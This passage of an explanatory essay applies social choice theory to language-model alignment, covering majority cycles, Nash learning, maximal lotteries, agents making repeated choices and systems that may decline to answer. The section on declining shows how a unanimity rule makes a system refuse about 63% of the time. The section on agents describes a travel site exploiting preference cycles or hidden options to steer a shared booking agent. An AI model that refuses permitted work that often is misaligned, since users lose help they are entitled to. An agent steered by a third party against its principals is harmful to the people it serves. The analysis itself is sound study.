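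Cycles matter more if they are common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no pair of answers is tied, some reward can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences do not form a cycle. With three answers, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast.

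To see why, suppose three people rank answers at random. Any three answers then have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is more than 43%. With 300 answers, it is more than 99%. Liu and colleagues also allow some answers to be more popular than others, if the gaps in popularity stay within fixed limits.

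But a cycle matters little if it is among bad answers, or among rewordings of the same good one. It matters more whether one answer beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of this also falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With seven people, multiplying the number of answers by 10,000 divides the probability by roughly 1,000. The assumptions are doubtful for factual questions, because nearly everybody may prefer a correct answer to any incorrect one. They seem more plausible for poems or advice.

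There is less direct evidence about real preferences. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. But the "voters" were measures of performance such as accuracy and speed, and the options were language models. The researchers also searched every set of three measures, which made a cycle easier to find.

Another argument for Nash learning is based on welfare instead of majorities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much average satisfaction a method can lose because comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much. Suppose each person's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably people pick the answer they like better. For large η, the best possible average can be up to about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves, and no method that uses one comparison from each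 person has a better guarantee. For ordinary reward training without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the ratio can be at least about η. These are worst cases, so they do not show which method does better on typical prompts.

### When each prompt needs only one answer

Someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding speech needs one speech, not a ranking of the alternatives. If majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking of the answers goes against at least one majority, and a model fully optimised for that ranking gives the same answer every time. A rule that only chooses an answer can treat such disagreements differently on different prompts.

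Consistency across menus may also matter little for a chatbot. It can write any text each time somebody asks the same question, so its menu of possible answers to that question rarely changes. Like the group that Kumabe and Mihara describe, it needs an undefeated option on only that menu.

Even without a social ranking, an AI system's choice has to be defensible. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) proposes that AI systems make decisions from explicitly stated principles and generate justifications that the people concerned will accept. The system does not have to rank every answer to do this, but a principle used to justify one choice may rule out a later one.

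A lottery is easier to defend for some questions than for others. If people disagree about the best opening line for a speech, giving different users different lines seems reasonable. But parents asking whether a medicine is safe for children should not get different advice because of a random draw.

A maximal lottery does not always represent minorities when people disagree. With only x and y available, it always chooses x, because x wins by 4 votes to 3. Liu and colleagues show that Nash learning mixes several answers only when no answer beats all the others. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, find that changing the size of the payoffs does not solve this. With many payoffs, the model still gives only the answer that beats all the others, if there is one, and no smooth payoff can guarantee in general that the model's answers match the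 distribution of people's preferences.

### When a system acts more than once

AI systems increasingly carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or buying supplies. Suppose the seven people share an AI agent that follows the majority whenever it compares two hotels. Because the majority preferences form a cycle, a travel site could get the agent to switch hotels repeatedly, charging a small fee each time, until it returned to the hotel it first booked.

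Even without fees, following every majority can be a bad policy. Suppose the agent often has to choose between two of the three hotels, and each pair comes up equally often. Following the majority means choosing x from the first pair, y from the second and z from the third, so the group stays in each hotel equally often. On average, everyone would be just as satisfied if the agent tossed a coin each time.

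If the agent instead used the ranking y, x, z, it would choose y twice and x once in every three trips. Compared with following the majority, the group would stay at y one more time and at z one less time. Five of the seven people would prefer that, although the ranking contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about repeated choices between two options, assuming that each person's satisfaction is a linear function of known features of the options. For any other way of deciding, a single reward function, used with some randomness, can match its average effect on each person exactly or as closely as we like. So if people care only about averages over many choices, allowing inconsistent choices has no advantage over using a ranking.

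Someone who controls the options can also steer the agent. Here is how four methods would choose for the seven people, assuming that developers fully optimise for the reward:

| Method | x, y and z available | Only x and y available |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fitted once, to all three | y always | y always |
| Reward fitted again for each menu | y always | x always |
| Maximal lottery | x 3/7, y 3/7, z 1/7 | x always |
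| Favourite of a person drawn at random | x 2/7, y 3/7, z 2/7 | x 4/7, y 3/7 |

A website that earns more from x than from y can hide z from an agent that uses a maximal lottery, which raises the chance of x from 3/7 to 1. Hiding z also helps x under the last method, a random dictatorship, but it cannot reduce the chance of y, because everyone whose favourite was y still has y as their favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their setting nobody can gain from misreporting her preferences to a random dictatorship. However, a random dictatorship sometimes makes the agent follow one person against the other six.

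Fitting a reward once protects the agent from people who would influence its choice by hiding options. But it gives some of that power to whoever chooses the answers used for training, just as the global Borda count gives some to whoever draws up the original list of options.

An agent doesn't need a full ordering to avoid paying for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. Acyclic preferences are enough, but an acyclic social rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives somebody extensive veto power when there are very many answers to choose from. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word strings. If eight billion people had to compare them all by such a rule, Blair and Pollak's formula implies that somebody would have a veto over more than 99.99% of the ordered pairs. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the theorem requires the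 rule to work even if people prefer nonsense to good advice. The theorem doesn't apply to reward models in any case, because they aggregate preferences by the Borda count, which violates independence.

It is often simpler for the agent to compare whole plans instead of single steps. It could list the hotels and possible changes, choose one plan, by lottery if necessary, and keep to it unless something important changes. This turns a series of choices into one choice from one menu. It works for a weekend trip but less well for an agent that manages a company's purchases for years, because new options will keep appearing and the agent will have to compare them with its earlier plans. Such an agent has much more reason to use a stable ranking, even if that ranking contradicts some majorities.

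### When a system can decline

The theorems on vetoes are about voters and committees, but we can also apply them to a system that may refuse to answer. Suppose it answers only when everyone prefers the answer to a refusal. Even if each of 1,000 people independently has a 99.9% chance of preferring the answer, the system will refuse about 63% of the time. Under Sen's Pareto extension rule, a single objection would instead produce a tie between answering and refusing, and whoever programs the system's default would decide between them.

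A majority vote between each answer and a refusal avoids both problems, much as a committee can vote on each proposal against the status quo. If z is a refusal and x and y are possible answers, this rule allows the seven people's system to give y but not x. The maximal lottery would still give x with probability 3/7. If x contained dangerous instructions, this risk would be a strong reason to remove such answers before drawing from the lottery.

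A veto is easier to justify over a person's own affairs, as with the restaurant partners' working hours. She might be able to stop a system from publishing her home address but not from discussing a law she dislikes. Several people can hold such vetoes as long as nobody can veto the system's refusal to answer. If one person could forbid every answer and another could forbid the refusal, the system would have no permitted option.

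Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a milder form of protection, which maximises total welfare subject to limits on how much any person or group may lose. They measure gains and losses against a random choice between two options, so a system can always ensure that nobody loses on average, if necessary by choosing at random. But a limit on average losses is a poor substitute for a veto when a single answer can do serious harm. For example, useful answers on other days would not make up for giving a woman's address to someone who is stalking her.
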